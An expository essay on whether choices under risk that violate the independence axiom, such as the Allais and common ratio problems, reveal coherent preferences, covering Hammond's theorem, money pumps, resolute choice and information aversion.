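# Do choices under risk reveal coherent preferences? Independence, its violations and the timing of decisions

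## Lotteries, the independence axiom and the choices that break it

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices relate to one another. The agent is usually a person, but it can also be a firm or a computer program. One large branch deals with risk, and its basic object is the lottery, which is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A raffle ticket is a lottery in this sense, and so is a guaranteed payment of 3000 dollars, which has one outcome with a probability of 1.

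Expected utility theory is the standard theory of how to choose between lotteries. It gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks lotteries by their average utility, weighted by probability. Since the 1940s, theorists have often worked in the other direction, starting from an agent's choices and working out which utilities, if any, would produce them. Such utilities exist only when the choices obey a handful of axioms, and in some famous problems many people make choices that break one of them, the independence axiom.

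Theorists have argued for seventy years about what such choices show. Some think the chooser is incoherent, and that a clever opponent could exploit this to take the chooser's money. Others think the chooser has a coherent preference that expected utility theory doesn't allow. Others think the problem was badly specified, because it leaves out when the chooser decides and when the chooser learns the result. And some think the choices reveal little, because people's answers are noisy and depend on how the question is presented.

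### From choices to a ranking

Economists and philosophers often mean different things by "prefers". In the tradition that economists call revealed preference, to prefer A to B is simply to choose A over B, or to be disposed to. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that A is better, which then explains the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out both readings and sides with the philosophers. A person can prefer A but choose B by mistake if preference is a judgment, but not if it is just the choice itself.

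Whichever reading one takes, the theory starts from comparisons of the form "A is at least as good as B, by this agent's lights", where A and B are lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the mathematician and the economist who founded game theory, put conditions on these comparisons. In the usual modern statement there are four:

- Completeness: for any A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
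- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then for any C and any probability p, getting A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as getting B with probability p and C otherwise.

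Completeness holds automatically if preference is defined as choice, since a person who must choose will choose something. It is much harder to justify if preference is a judgment about which option is better. Someone may have no settled view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, and that person is not obviously irrational. Many decision theorists therefore require only that the agent could fill the gaps in their preferences without violating any of the other conditions.

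Complete and transitive preferences rank the options, and any ranking of a finite set can be represented by giving better options higher numbers. These numbers represent only the order, so averaging them is not meaningful. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, two options are numbered 2 and 4, and another two are numbered 0 and 5. An even chance of the first two averages 3, and an even chance of the second two averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first. A ranking of outcomes therefore does not settle how to rank gambles over them.

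Continuity and independence close that gap. Under continuity, no outcome is so terrible that even the smallest chance of it is intolerable. People sometimes object that they would never risk death for ten dollars. The standard reply is that they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

Under the independence axiom, a choice between two lotteries should not depend on what they have in common. Suppose the agent must choose A or B before a coin toss, and will get the chosen option if the coin lands heads but C if it lands tails. The choice makes no difference if the coin lands tails, so it should depend only on whether the agent prefers A or B. In *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, a survey of the rival theories, Starmer (2000) attributes most of expected utility theory's empirical content to this axiom, which most of the rivals relax.

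### What the theorem delivers

Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging utilities in 1738, long before the axioms, to deal with a puzzle about a coin game. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2 dollars if that happens on the first throw, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The average payoff is infinite, but Bernoulli thought that hardly anyone would pay more than a small sum to play. He concluded that people value money by its utility, and a gamble by its average utility. According to Starmer, the proposal was unpopular with economists in the first half of the twentieth century because it assumed that utility is a quantity one can add and multiply, an assumption they were abandoning.

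Von Neumann and Morgenstern brought it back by deriving the quantity from preferences. Their theorem runs as follows. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. For a lottery with outcomes x₁, x₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the expected utility is

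p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

The utility function is unique up to a positive linear transformation. If u represents the agent's preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in where zero is and how big a degree is. We can therefore say that an outcome lies three quarters of the way from a worse one to a better one, but not that it is "twice as good" as another, because moving the zero changes the ratio.

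*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* states the theorem carefully, claiming only that an agent who meets the axioms "can be represented as" having certain numerical desires. The agent need not feel anything in proportion to u, or do any multiplication or addition. If there is an explanatory link between the preferences and the numbers, it is that a lottery gets the higher number because the agent prefers it.

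The function u also does not permit comparisons between people. Two travellers might rank the same three holidays identically, and be indifferent between the same gambles on them, even if one loves the top holiday and the other merely dislikes it least. Nor does u separate different reasons for avoiding risk. A person could turn down a fair bet because extra money matters less and less to them or because they dislike taking chances as such, and both would appear as a bend in the same curve. Starmer counts this economy as part of what makes the theory so usable, though it is also one of the features critics later challenged.

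### Reading a utility from a choice

The theorem also provides a way to measure utility. If the outcomes are nothing, 3000 and 4000, we can set u(0) = 0 and u(4000) = 1, because the zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. An experimenter can then find u(3000) by asking someone to choose between 3000 for sure and some chance of 4000.

At a 99% chance the agent presumably takes the gamble, and at a 10% chance the sure money. Somewhere between there is a chance at which the agent finds the two equally good (continuity guarantees that it exists), and the experimenter can close in on it by raising and lowering the odds. Say it turns out to be 85%. Indifference means equal expected utility, so

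u(3000) = 0.85 × u(4000) + 0.15 × u(0) = 0.85.

Someone who cared only about average winnings would have switched at 75%, because 75% of 4000 is 3000. The extra ten percentage points measure this agent's caution over this range of money. An experimenter who instead set u(0) = 1 and u(4000) = 5 would get u(3000) = 4.4, which represents the same preference on another scale.

The experimenter can use this number from one choice to predict others. A 25% chance of 3000 is worth 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 to this agent, and a 20% chance of 4000 is worth 0.20, so the agent should choose the 25% chance of 3000. A bolder agent, with a switching point of 78%, should choose the 20% chance of 4000 (0.20 against 0.195), and should also prefer an 80% chance of 4000 to a sure 3000. The theory allows any degree of caution or boldness, but it requires an agent who prefers the sure 3000 to the 80% chance of 4000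 to also prefer the 25% chance of 3000 to the 20% chance of 4000.

### Allais's choices

The French economist Maurice Allais doubted that people's answers hang together in this way, and in 1953 he published problems meant to show that they do not. His original sums were in francs. In the dollar version that Starmer gives, the first choice is between

- 1 million for sure, and
- a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

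The second choice is between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million, and both options pay nothing otherwise. Allais expected many people to take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of 5 million in the second, and evidence soon showed that many do.

Numbered tickets make the clash with independence visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses them for a version with smaller prizes, and the device works just as well for the millions. Let someone draw one ticket out of a hundred:

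| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, safer option | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| First problem, riskier option | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| Second problem, safer option | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Second problem, riskier option | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

In each problem, the last column is the same for both options. Without that column, the two problems are identical. Independence implies that the column makes no difference, so a person who takes the safer option in one problem should take it in the other. Economists call violations of this the common consequence effect, after the prize the two options share.

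The algebra leads to the same conclusion. After subtracting the shared 89% from both sides, preferring the sure million means that 0.11·u(1 million) is greater than 0.10·u(5 million) + 0.01·u(0). Preferring the riskier option in the second problem means the reverse inequality, so no u satisfies both.

Most people who make these choices can give plausible reasons for them. In the first problem, someone who gambles and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a guaranteed million. In the second, nothing is by far the most likely result whichever option they choose, so a slightly larger chance of it seems worth accepting for a prize five times the size. The pattern is called the "Allais paradox" because many people find independence compelling in the abstract, yet still find their own choices reasonable after someone has pointed out the conflict.

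### The common ratio problems

Allais also had a second, simpler kind of example, which the rest of the argument about timing uses. Jain and Nielsen (2024) quote his version in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*. The first choice is between 100 million for sure and a 98% chance of 500 million. The second is between a 1% chance of 100 million and a 0.98% chance of 500 million. The prizes are the same in both choices, but the second divides each chance of winning by 100.

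The standard version comes from the 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They gave students and staff hypothetical choices, with sums in Israeli pounds.

| | Safer option | Share choosing it | Riskier option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | 3000 for sure | 80% | 80% chance of 4000 | 20% |
| Second problem | 25% chance of 3000 | 35% | 20% chance of 4000 | 65% |

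Here the second pair is the first with both chances of winning divided by four. Set u(0) = 0 and u(4000) = 1 as before. Choosing the sure 3000 over an 80% chance of 4000 requires u(3000) to be greater than 0.8. Choosing a 20% chance of 4000 over a 25% chance of 3000 requires 0.25·u(3000) to be less than 0.20, so u(3000) must be less than 0.8. No value of u(3000) meets both requirements, yet the sizes of the two majorities imply that at least 45% of respondents made both choices. This pattern is called the common ratio effect.

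Let A be a sure 3000, B an 80% chance of 4000, C nothing, and p a quarter. Mixing A with C gives a 25% chance of 3000. Mixing B with C gives a quarter of 80%, or a 20% chance of 4000. By the axiom, an agent who picks A over B should also pick the first mixture over the second.

The violations of independence impressed economists, Starmer explains, because most went in the same direction. A few inconsistent answers would have proved little, since no theory predicts every choice. If people were just careless, we would expect as many to switch from risky to safe as from safe to risky, but in study after study most switches were from safe to risky. Kahneman and Tversky explained this by the certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to an outcome they are sure to get.

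That explanation now looks less secure than the violations themselves. Jain and Nielsen point out that about a third of the papers in a recent survey of common ratio experiments reuse the exact numbers from 1979, and that experimenters have tended to set the sure payment so that most people will take it. A person who starts with the safe option can violate independence only by switching to the risky one, so most subjects in these experiments could violate it in only one direction. Jain and Nielsen instead used 45 lotteries spread across the possible ways of dividing probability among prizes of $10, $20 and $30. They offered subjects a choice between each lottery drawn from this set and a sure $20, then mixed both options with a third lottery in three different proportions to see whether the choice changed. Subjects who chose the sure $20 violated independence about 15% of the time. Those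 who chose the risky lottery violated it almost 40% of the time, by switching to the safer option. Violations are therefore common, but the direction usually reported may depend a good deal on the numbers experimenters have used.

### What the inference takes for granted

The contradiction (more than 0.8 and less than 0.8) depends on some premises that are not stated in either problem.

One assumption is that the outcomes are fully described. The calculation used a single u(0) throughout, but getting nothing after turning down a certain 3000 may be a worse experience than getting nothing in a gamble that would probably have paid nothing anyway. Suppose the first kind of nothing has utility −d, where d is positive, and the second kind still has utility 0. Then the first choice requires only that u(3000) exceed 0.8 − 0.2d, while the second still requires that it be less than 0.8. If d = 0.5,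 any value between 0.7 and 0.8 satisfies both conditions, and the contradiction disappears. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia concludes only that Allais's choices violate independence given how the options have been described. But if theorists may redescribe outcomes however they like, they can make any choices consistent with the axiom, and it no longer rules anything out.

The inference also assumes that the agent's utilities are the same in both problems. But people get tired, learn how gambles work, and answer the same question differently ten minutes later. Starmer cites several studies in which between a quarter and a third of subjects gave different answers when they were given the same pair of lotteries twice. If someone's u(3000) fluctuates around 0.8, it could be above 0.8 in one problem and below it in the other, so their choices could violate independence without their having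 any stable attitude that conflicts with it.

The inference also assumes that no other decision depends on the result. A tenant, for example, might have to sign or refuse a lease today, need 3000 for the deposit, and not learn the outcome of any gamble until next week. With 3000 for sure, the tenant can sign. With an 80% chance of 4000, signing is too risky. In the second problem, both gambles are too risky to sign on, so the tenant refuses the lease either way and chooses the larger prize. This produces the usual pair of choices, yet the tenant may well be maximising expected utility across all their decisions. Kahneman and Tversky's problems mention no such outside decision, but they do not rule one out.

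Finally, the inference treats each answer as an answer to that question alone. Experimenters commonly ask a subject dozens of questions and then pay out on one of them, drawn at random. The whole session is then one large gamble for the subject, and the best answer to question 7 could depend on the answer to question 12. For this reason, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, gave each subject just one task for real money. Predicting how extra questions would affect behaviour requires assumptions about how people handle gambles that unfold in stages, and they wanted to test those assumptions. However, an experimenter who gets only one paid choice from each person cannot observe anyone contradicting themselves, and has to compare groups.

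### Four links between the two problems

In the problems as Kahneman and Tversky posed them, nothing happens between the decision and the result, and nothing connects the sure 3000 with the 25% chance of it except arithmetic. One can, however, build a bridge between the two out of intermediate problems, each of which differs from its neighbour in a single respect. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, used four principles of choice over time to sort the explanations of the effect in this way. The bridge has five forms of the problem:

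- (a) The agent chooses now between 3000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4000.
- (b) A chance event comes first. With probability 75% the agent gets nothing and everything is over. With probability 25% the agent survives, and then faces the choice in (a).
- (c) The same chance event lies ahead, but the agent must decide before it whether to take the 3000 or the 80% chance in case of survival. There is no revising later.
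- (d) The agent chooses between two compound lotteries, that is, lotteries whose prizes may themselves be lotteries. One gives a 25% chance of receiving 3000 for sure. The other gives a 25% chance of receiving an 80% chance of 4000.
- (e) The agent chooses between a 25% chance of 3000 and a 20% chance of 4000.

Forms (a) and (e) are the two common ratio problems. Every form has a safer option with a payoff of 3000 and a riskier one with a payoff of 4000.

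Separability links (a) to (b). It is the principle that a choice at some point in a decision tree depends only on what can still happen from there. When the agent chooses in (b), it has already survived the 75% chance of getting nothing, so it faces the same options as in (a), with the same prizes and odds. The 2010 paper by Cubitt and colleagues defines the principle as requiring the agent to choose at that point as if the remaining part of the tree were the entire problem. Much of the literature calls this consequentialism, a name also used for a family of moral theories and for at least one stronger principle in decision theory.

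Timing independence links (b) to (c). The argument for it is that the decision counts only if the agent survives, whether the agent makes it before or after learning of survival. But the agent's position differs in the two cases. In (c) the agent still faces a 75% chance of nothing, and both options look like long shots. In (b) the agent can have the 3000 for certain. Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, state the principle as indifference between facing the choice in (b) and facing the one in (c). This differs from choosing the same option in both, because a person could dislike having to commit early and still commit to the option they would have picked later.

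Frame independence connects (c) and (d), which have the same chances at each stage and the same moment of decision. They differ only in framing. In (c) the agent adopts a plan for what to do if they survive, while in (d) the agent picks one of two objects, each with its odds built in.

The last link, between (d) and (e), is the reduction of compound lotteries, which treats a gamble in stages as the one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities. A quarter of 80% is 20%, so the second compound lottery in (d) becomes a 20% chance of 4000. Readers tend to miss this assumption because the usual presentations of the axioms, including the Stanford Encyclopedia's and Starmer's, make it implicitly, before introducing independence.

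If an agent respects all four links, each choice from (a) to (e) matches the next, so no common ratio effect can occur. An agent who takes the safer option in (a) and the riskier one in (e) must therefore have broken at least one link.

The same argument works if any lottery A replaces the 3000, any B replaces the 80% chance, any C replaces the nothing that follows elimination, and any probability p replaces the 25%. Form (a) is then a choice between A and B, form (e) is a choice between their mixtures with C, and the step from one to the other is the independence axiom. One can therefore read independence as a combination of principles of dynamic choice, as Hey and Paradiso report of several works from the 1990s. Each of the four principles is weaker than the axiom, and a person can give up any one of them and keep the others.

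Other divisions are possible. Some theorists distinguish two versions of the axiom. Mixture independence, which Jain and Nielsen test, concerns one-stage lotteries and compares (a) directly with (e). Compound independence goes only as far as (d), so an agent who satisfies it can still show the common ratio effect by violating reduction. *When Allais meets Ulysses* uses three principles, dynamic consistency (the agent carries out the plan it made at the start), consequentialism and reduction, and does not treat frame independence separately. The finer division is more useful here because competing accounts of the effect place the violation at different steps.

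A defender of independence thinks reason requires all four links, so it hardly matters to the defender which one a person breaks. The usual target of the argument is an agent who plans to take the riskier option in (c) but, after surviving, takes the 3000 in (b). This agent keeps separability, gives up timing independence, and fails to carry out a plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

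The economist Mark Machina, who wrote the best-known defence of preferences without independence in 1989, gives up separability instead. On his account, as Cubitt and colleagues reconstruct it in their 2010 paper, the surviving agent in (b) looks back at the whole tree. The agent treats taking the 3000 as the 25% chance of 3000 it was at the outset, and the gamble as a 20% chance of 4000. Since the agent prefers the second, it takes the gamble, as planned. It therefore turns down the 3000 in (b) after surviving the earlier risk, although it would accept the same offer on its own in (a). Other theorists who do without independence keep separability and question reduction.

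Reduction also fails if people care when they learn the outcome, because they learn something early in a two-stage gamble but not in a one-stage gamble. The tenant with the lease is a different case, because the problem there is the assumption that no other decision is pending. The tenant may accept all four principles once the decision tree includes the lease.

Those who suspect noise or wording doubt that the agent is stable, that the questions are isolated from one another and, where the description itself moves people, that frame independence holds. They are also right that "at least one link must break" is true only for an agent whose answers are exact. If an agent sometimes answers (a) differently when asked it again, a difference between (a) and (e) in one sitting does not by itself show that any link broke. Many choices at each of the five forms are needed to find where the proportion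 choosing each option shifts. Cubitt and colleagues ran such an experiment with real money in 1998 and found the shift at timing independence, a principle that most existing theories had taken for granted.

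## The case that violating independence is incoherent

The American statistician Leonard Savage made the usual pair of choices in Allais's problems, and he reports in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that he still felt drawn to both. He then laid out the gambles as a hundred numbered tickets. His choice made a difference only if he drew one of tickets 1 to 11, so he asked what he would want in that case and found that he wanted the certain prize. He therefore kept his choice in the first problem, reversed his choice in the second, and concluded that he had corrected an error.

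This correction relies on the sure-thing principle. Savage introduced it with the example of a businessman who is considering buying a property and thinks the coming presidential election matters to the decision. The businessman works out that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. He should therefore buy without waiting for the result. As an axiom, the principle covers any two options that yield the same outcome unless some event occurs. A preference between them should depend only on what they yield if the event occurs, so replacing the shared outcome with another should not change the preference. Savage's axiom applies to events whether or not their probabilities are known, while the independence axiom applies to lotteries with known probabilities.

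Savage's change of mind is weak evidence on its own, because he had built a theory on the principle and someone else can read the same list of tickets and keep both choices. But the list shows that anyone who keeps both must let what ticket 50 pays affect whether to gamble with ticket 5. It takes a further argument to show that this is a mistake and not just an unusual taste. The best-known arguments involve decisions made in stages over time.

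### Raiffa's urn

Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, gave such an argument in 1968, which Lotito describes in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and the agent will draw one ball at nine o'clock. An orange ball wins some prize Q. A white ball wins a choice between 1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At 8:55 someone asks the agent to announce what it will choose if the ball is white. If it is white, the agent makes the actual choice at 9:05.

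Raiffa asks whether the choice at 9:05 should depend on what Q was. It seems not, because an agent who has drawn a white ball can no longer win Q. He also asks whether the announcement at 8:55 should differ from the choice at 9:05. Again it seems not, because the agent knows when making the announcement that it matters only if the ball is white.

An agent who answers no to both of Raiffa's questions must make the same announcement whatever Q is. If Q is 1 million, the two announcements amount to the two options in Allais's first problem. If Q is nothing, they amount to the two options in his second. Anyone who makes the usual choices in both problems must announce the sure million when Q is 1 million and the gamble when Q is nothing, and so must answer yes to at least one of the questions.

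The argument uses three familiar premises. Here, separability means making the 9:05 choice without regard to Q, and timing independence means making the same choice at 8:55 as at 9:05. Reduction means treating the two-stage draw from the urn as one of Allais's one-stage gambles.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond turned this style of argument into a theorem, published as Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*. He doesn't assume that the agent has preferences at all. He starts with a rule of behaviour, which marks one or more options as acceptable at every decision point of a tree, and asks what the rule must look like if it meets certain conditions. His later restatement, Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, gives three:

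- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite decision tree that one could build from the outcomes in question.
- Consistency in subtrees: the rule accepts the same options at a decision point whether that point lies inside a larger tree or begins a tree of its own. This is separability.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries over final outcomes available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both, however different the trees' shapes.

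This last condition is much stronger than separability. It includes reduction, because only the final probabilities of the outcomes count. It also includes dynamic consistency, because choosing a complete plan at the start and choosing step by step make the same lotteries available, so they must lead to the same result.

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, divide the premises differently. They assume that the agent's plans always maximise a single ranking of final lotteries, and that the agent makes the same choice at a final decision point in every tree that contains it.

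The proof has three steps.

Hammond first derives a ranking from what the agent's rule accepts in decision trees with a single choice between two lotteries. The rule must accept at least one of them, and we count an accepted lottery as at least as good as the other. If the rule accepts both, we count the agent as indifferent. This makes the ranking complete by definition, since even an agent that has no view and would take either lottery counts as indifferent.

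Next he shows that the ranking has no cycles. Suppose the agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The rule must still accept at least one of the three when all are available, say A. Suppose also that the agent faces a tree in which it first either takes B or moves on to a choice between A and C. At that later point it picks C, as it would if the choice stood alone, so it can never end up with A. But the tree offers the same three lotteries as the direct choice, so A should be among the results. This contradiction rules out A, and similar trees rule out B and C. Trees of this kind also deal with ties, which gives full transitivity.

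The last step derives independence. Consider a tree in which the agent has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between a sure 3000 and an 80% chance of 4000, and otherwise gets nothing. If the agent takes the 3000 when offered this choice alone, it must also take it here, by consistency in subtrees, which gives it a 25% chance of 3000 overall. The tree offers the same lotteries as a direct choice between a 25% chance of 3000 and a 20% chance of 4000, so by consequentialism the agent must take the 25% chance of 3000 in the direct choice too. The same reasoning applies to any lotteries and any positive probability, which establishes the independence axiom.

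The three conditions imply nothing beyond a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. Hammond points out that an agent with any such ranking can meet all three by following it in every tree. The conditions don't quite imply expected utility. In Hammond's counterexample, an agent ranks lotteries over three outcomes by the probability of the best one, and considers the probability of the middle one only to break ties. Mixing two lotteries with a common third shrinks the differences between them but doesn't change their order, so independence holds. But no utility function represents this ranking, under which the agent prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, to getting the middle outcome for certain.

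Hammond excludes it by adding a continuity condition. If an option remains acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach a limit, it must also be acceptable at the limit. With this condition, the agent must maximise expected utility. The treatment leaves out zero-probability branches, and in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* Hammond concedes that his earlier work could not handle them satisfactorily.

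### Paying twice for the same ticket

Hammond's theorem shows that someone who violates independence must break one of the theorem's premises. A money-pump argument is meant to show that this person is also worse off by their own standards.

Suppose an agent has the usual common ratio preferences. It prefers a sure 3000 to an 80% chance of 4000, but prefers a 20% chance of 4000 to a 25% chance of 3000. It holds a ticket with a 25% chance of winning 3000 in a draw at noon. In the morning a trader offers, for a fee of 10, to change the prize from 3000 to an 80% chance of 4000. The agent pays because the new ticket gives a 20% chance of 4000 overall, which it prefers.

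The ticket has a 75% chance of losing at noon, in which case the agent is down 10. If it wins, the agent holds an 80% chance of 4000, and the trader offers to replace this with a sure 3000 for another 10. The agent prefers the sure 3000 and pays again.

| Noon draw | If the agent never trades | If it makes both trades |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket loses (75%) | 0 | −10 |
| Ticket wins (25%) | 3000 | 2980 |

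The agent is worse off however the draw comes out, by 12.50 on average. The example assumes that the agent's preferences are strong enough for it to trade despite the fees, but an agent that strictly prefers one lottery to another should be willing to pay some small amount for the better one. The example also assumes reduction, which the agent uses to value the new ticket in the morning, and separability, which it uses at noon when it compares the 3000 with the gamble as though there had been no earlier risk.

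In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson counts an agent as money-pumped only if it knew in advance what decisions it would face and still ended up paying for something it could have kept for free. This definition answers the objection that the trader simply knew more than the agent. We therefore assume that the agent knows from the start that both offers are coming.

A naive agent still loses. It chooses the best available plan, which is to swap once and then hold on, giving it a 20% chance of 4000 for a single fee. It doesn't consider whether it will follow the plan, and at noon it swaps again. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes naive choice from myopic choice, in which the agent treats each offer as the only decision it will ever make, but a myopic agent makes the same two trades.

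### Paying to tie one's own hands

A sophisticated agent works backwards from the last decision. It foresees that it will pay to swap the gamble for 3000 if the ticket wins. The morning trade therefore leads to 2980 or a loss of 10, which is worse in every case than keeping the ticket. So the agent refuses the morning trade and loses nothing.

Suppose instead that this agent starts with an 80% chance of 4000 as its prize if the ticket wins, plus the right to exchange that prize for 3000, free of charge, after the noon draw. In the morning the agent wants to keep the gamble, because it prefers a 20% chance of 4000 to a 25% chance of 3000. But it foresees that if the ticket wins, it will make the exchange. So when the trader offers to cancel the right for 10, the agent accepts. It ends up with a 20% chance of 4000, minus the 10 it paid, when it could have had the same chance for nothing by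 never making the exchange.

Theorists disagree about whether this is a money pump. LessWrong is a forum where writers often use money pumps to predict how advanced AI will behave. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay posted there, originally claimed that sophisticated choosers are immune because they never make a plan they will later abandon. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment that such agents sometimes settle for a plan they consider worse, at the outset, than another they could have followed. On the usual definition that is a money pump, since the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. The author conceded the point and added a correction.

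One can object that the agent paid only once, got something it wanted and never reversed itself. Nor was the free option really open to it, since only paying in the morning would make it hold on at noon. Gustafsson considers the same objection for agents with cyclic preferences. He grants that paying may be rational given those preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves because they make the free option unavailable.

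Lotito retells Hammond's example of a person who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but who knows that after trying it they will want to continue. This person sensibly refuses the drug, and might sensibly pay to keep away from it, because trying it would change their tastes. The agent in the lottery case ranks lotteries the same way all day, yet it pays to restrain a later self who has learned only that the ticket won, a possibility the plan already covered. This is much harder to excuse than paying to avoid the drug, though it isn't obviously irrational if the agent thinks that past risks should count.

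The pump with the cancelled right also avoids a weakness of backward induction. Working backwards can require an agent to trust its own rationality at points it could reach only by having already chosen irrationally, and it's unclear why it should. In this pump, paying ends the decision. Suppose refusing to pay were rational. An agent that refused would then still be rational at noon and would take the 3000, which would leave it with a lottery it likes less than the one it could have bought. Refusing is therefore irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses this design, with the payment up front, against circular preferences.

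### Paying not to know

The decision theorist Peter Wakker found in 1988 that someone who violates independence will sometimes refuse free information. This is another sign of incoherence, and it doesn't depend on a trader. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel restates the argument in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”* (1989) and suggests a version he finds more provocative, in which the chance event has already happened.

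In the noon draw example, the result is in a sealed envelope, which the agent may open before choosing between a sure 3000 and an 80% chance of 4000. It will receive what it chose only if the ticket won. If it opens the envelope and sees that the ticket won, it will take the 3000. If the ticket lost, the choice makes no difference. Opening the envelope therefore amounts to a 25% chance of 3000. Leaving the envelope shut and choosing the gamble amounts to a 20% chance of 4000, which the agent prefers. So it will leave the envelope shut, and would even pay a little to avoid being told the result.

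The economist David Kelsey observes in the same exchange that this information is worth nothing to an expected utility maximiser, because such an agent makes the same choice with or without it.

Sobel shows that the argument depends on a single chance event settling both lotteries. Suppose instead that the 3000 and the gamble each had their own noon draw, with a 25% chance of success, and that the agent could see both results before choosing. The agent would take the 3000 whenever its draw succeeded, and the gamble when only the gamble's draw succeeded. This gives a 25% chance of 3000 and a further 15% chance of 4000, which nearly anyone would prefer to a 20% chance of 4000. So people who violate independence don't avoid information in general. Wakker needs only the weaker claim that there is always some arrangement in which they would avoid it.

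Kelsey gives several cases where refusing free information seems reasonable. Someone might refuse a cancer test because a positive result would make it impossible to buy medical insurance, but that information removes options, unlike the information in Wakker's problem. Kelsey's harder case is a person who may carry a gene that will kill them at around forty, and who would rather not live with that knowledge even if it would change nothing they could do. Wakker replied that the person should be indifferent to the test if it really affects neither later actions nor later utility, but he thought that in practice the knowledge would affect utility. That seems the right answer to the gene case, since dread is part of what happens to the person. It doesn't help the agent with the envelope, which feels no dread and is only guarding against its own next choice.

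Hill (2018) disputes the general conclusion, using a model of the contingencies that the agent itself has in mind. In this model, free information never has negative value for agents who depart from expected utility, as long as it does not compromise information they otherwise expected to receive.

Irving LaValle, another commentator in the exchange, thought that Wakker's argument was sound and that violating independence had even worse effects. Analysts normally cut a decision tree off at a convenient point and replace everything beyond it with a single value. LaValle argues that this is unsafe when independence fails, because the far branches can change the ranking of the options at the start. To be confident of a first step, the agent would need a tree that covered everything it cared about in the future. This objection is more about workload than coherence, but it is serious for anyone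 who has to make actual decisions. LaValle also admitted that he probably violated independence often in casual choices.

### How much the premises can bear

Defenders of independence object that, even though nothing unexpected happens, the agent ends up with something worse in every event than another result its own choices could have given it. A person might accept this and still be unconcerned, because traders with perfect knowledge of one's preferences are rare and an occasional loss of 10 may be worth accepting to keep one's own attitude to risk. But the objection doesn't depend on the odds of meeting such a trader. The loss can be of anything the agent would rather keep, and the envelope example involves no opponent at all.

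This looks like a defect in the combination of the agent's preferences and its way of choosing, so changing either would remove it. *On The Independence Axiom* points out that Hammond's premises are sufficient for independence, while dynamic consistency alone is enough to prevent the money pump. An agent that follows resolute choice, keeping to its original plan, violates independence but makes neither the second trade nor the payment to cancel its right. It gives up separability rather than dynamic consistency. Whether violating independence is incoherent therefore depends largely on whether reason requires separability.

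Hammond regards his version as almost a tautology. An agent that has reached some point in a tree faces only what lies ahead, so earlier advice has no force unless the agent still agrees with it. If keeping a resolution matters to the agent, we should include it in the description of the outcomes. Machina replied that separability over time is a dynamic version of the same separability that people who violate independence reject. Gul and Lantto call this reply quite compelling. Machina's reply doesn't show that separability is false, but it limits whom Hammond's argument can convince. The argument can still persuade someone who is unsure about independence but confident about separability, whereas anyone who thinks that a gamble has to be judged as a whole will doubt both for the same reason.

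Hammond advises enlarging the outcomes, but he accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if we may add anything at all, and that it has content only once we fix what counts as an outcome. His advice is also in tension with his demand that the rule cover every tree. Suppose we count "nothing, after turning down a certain 3000" as an outcome. The rule must then cover trees in which this outcome occurs even though nobody offered a certain 3000, and no one could face such a tree. Sobel cites the philosopher Paul Weirich's related observation that utility theory needs prizes that can come with any probability and do not belong to particular lotteries. One could drop the impossible trees, but the proof uses freely constructed trees at every step.

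Gustafsson proposes that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. He argues that it is never rational to care merely that one could have kept something for free. Thornley, who also defends independence, counts extra disappointment as a difference between outcomes, so people who would feel it can make Allais's choices without violating the axiom. On this view, the charge of incoherence is sound but may apply to relatively few of the people who make those choices.

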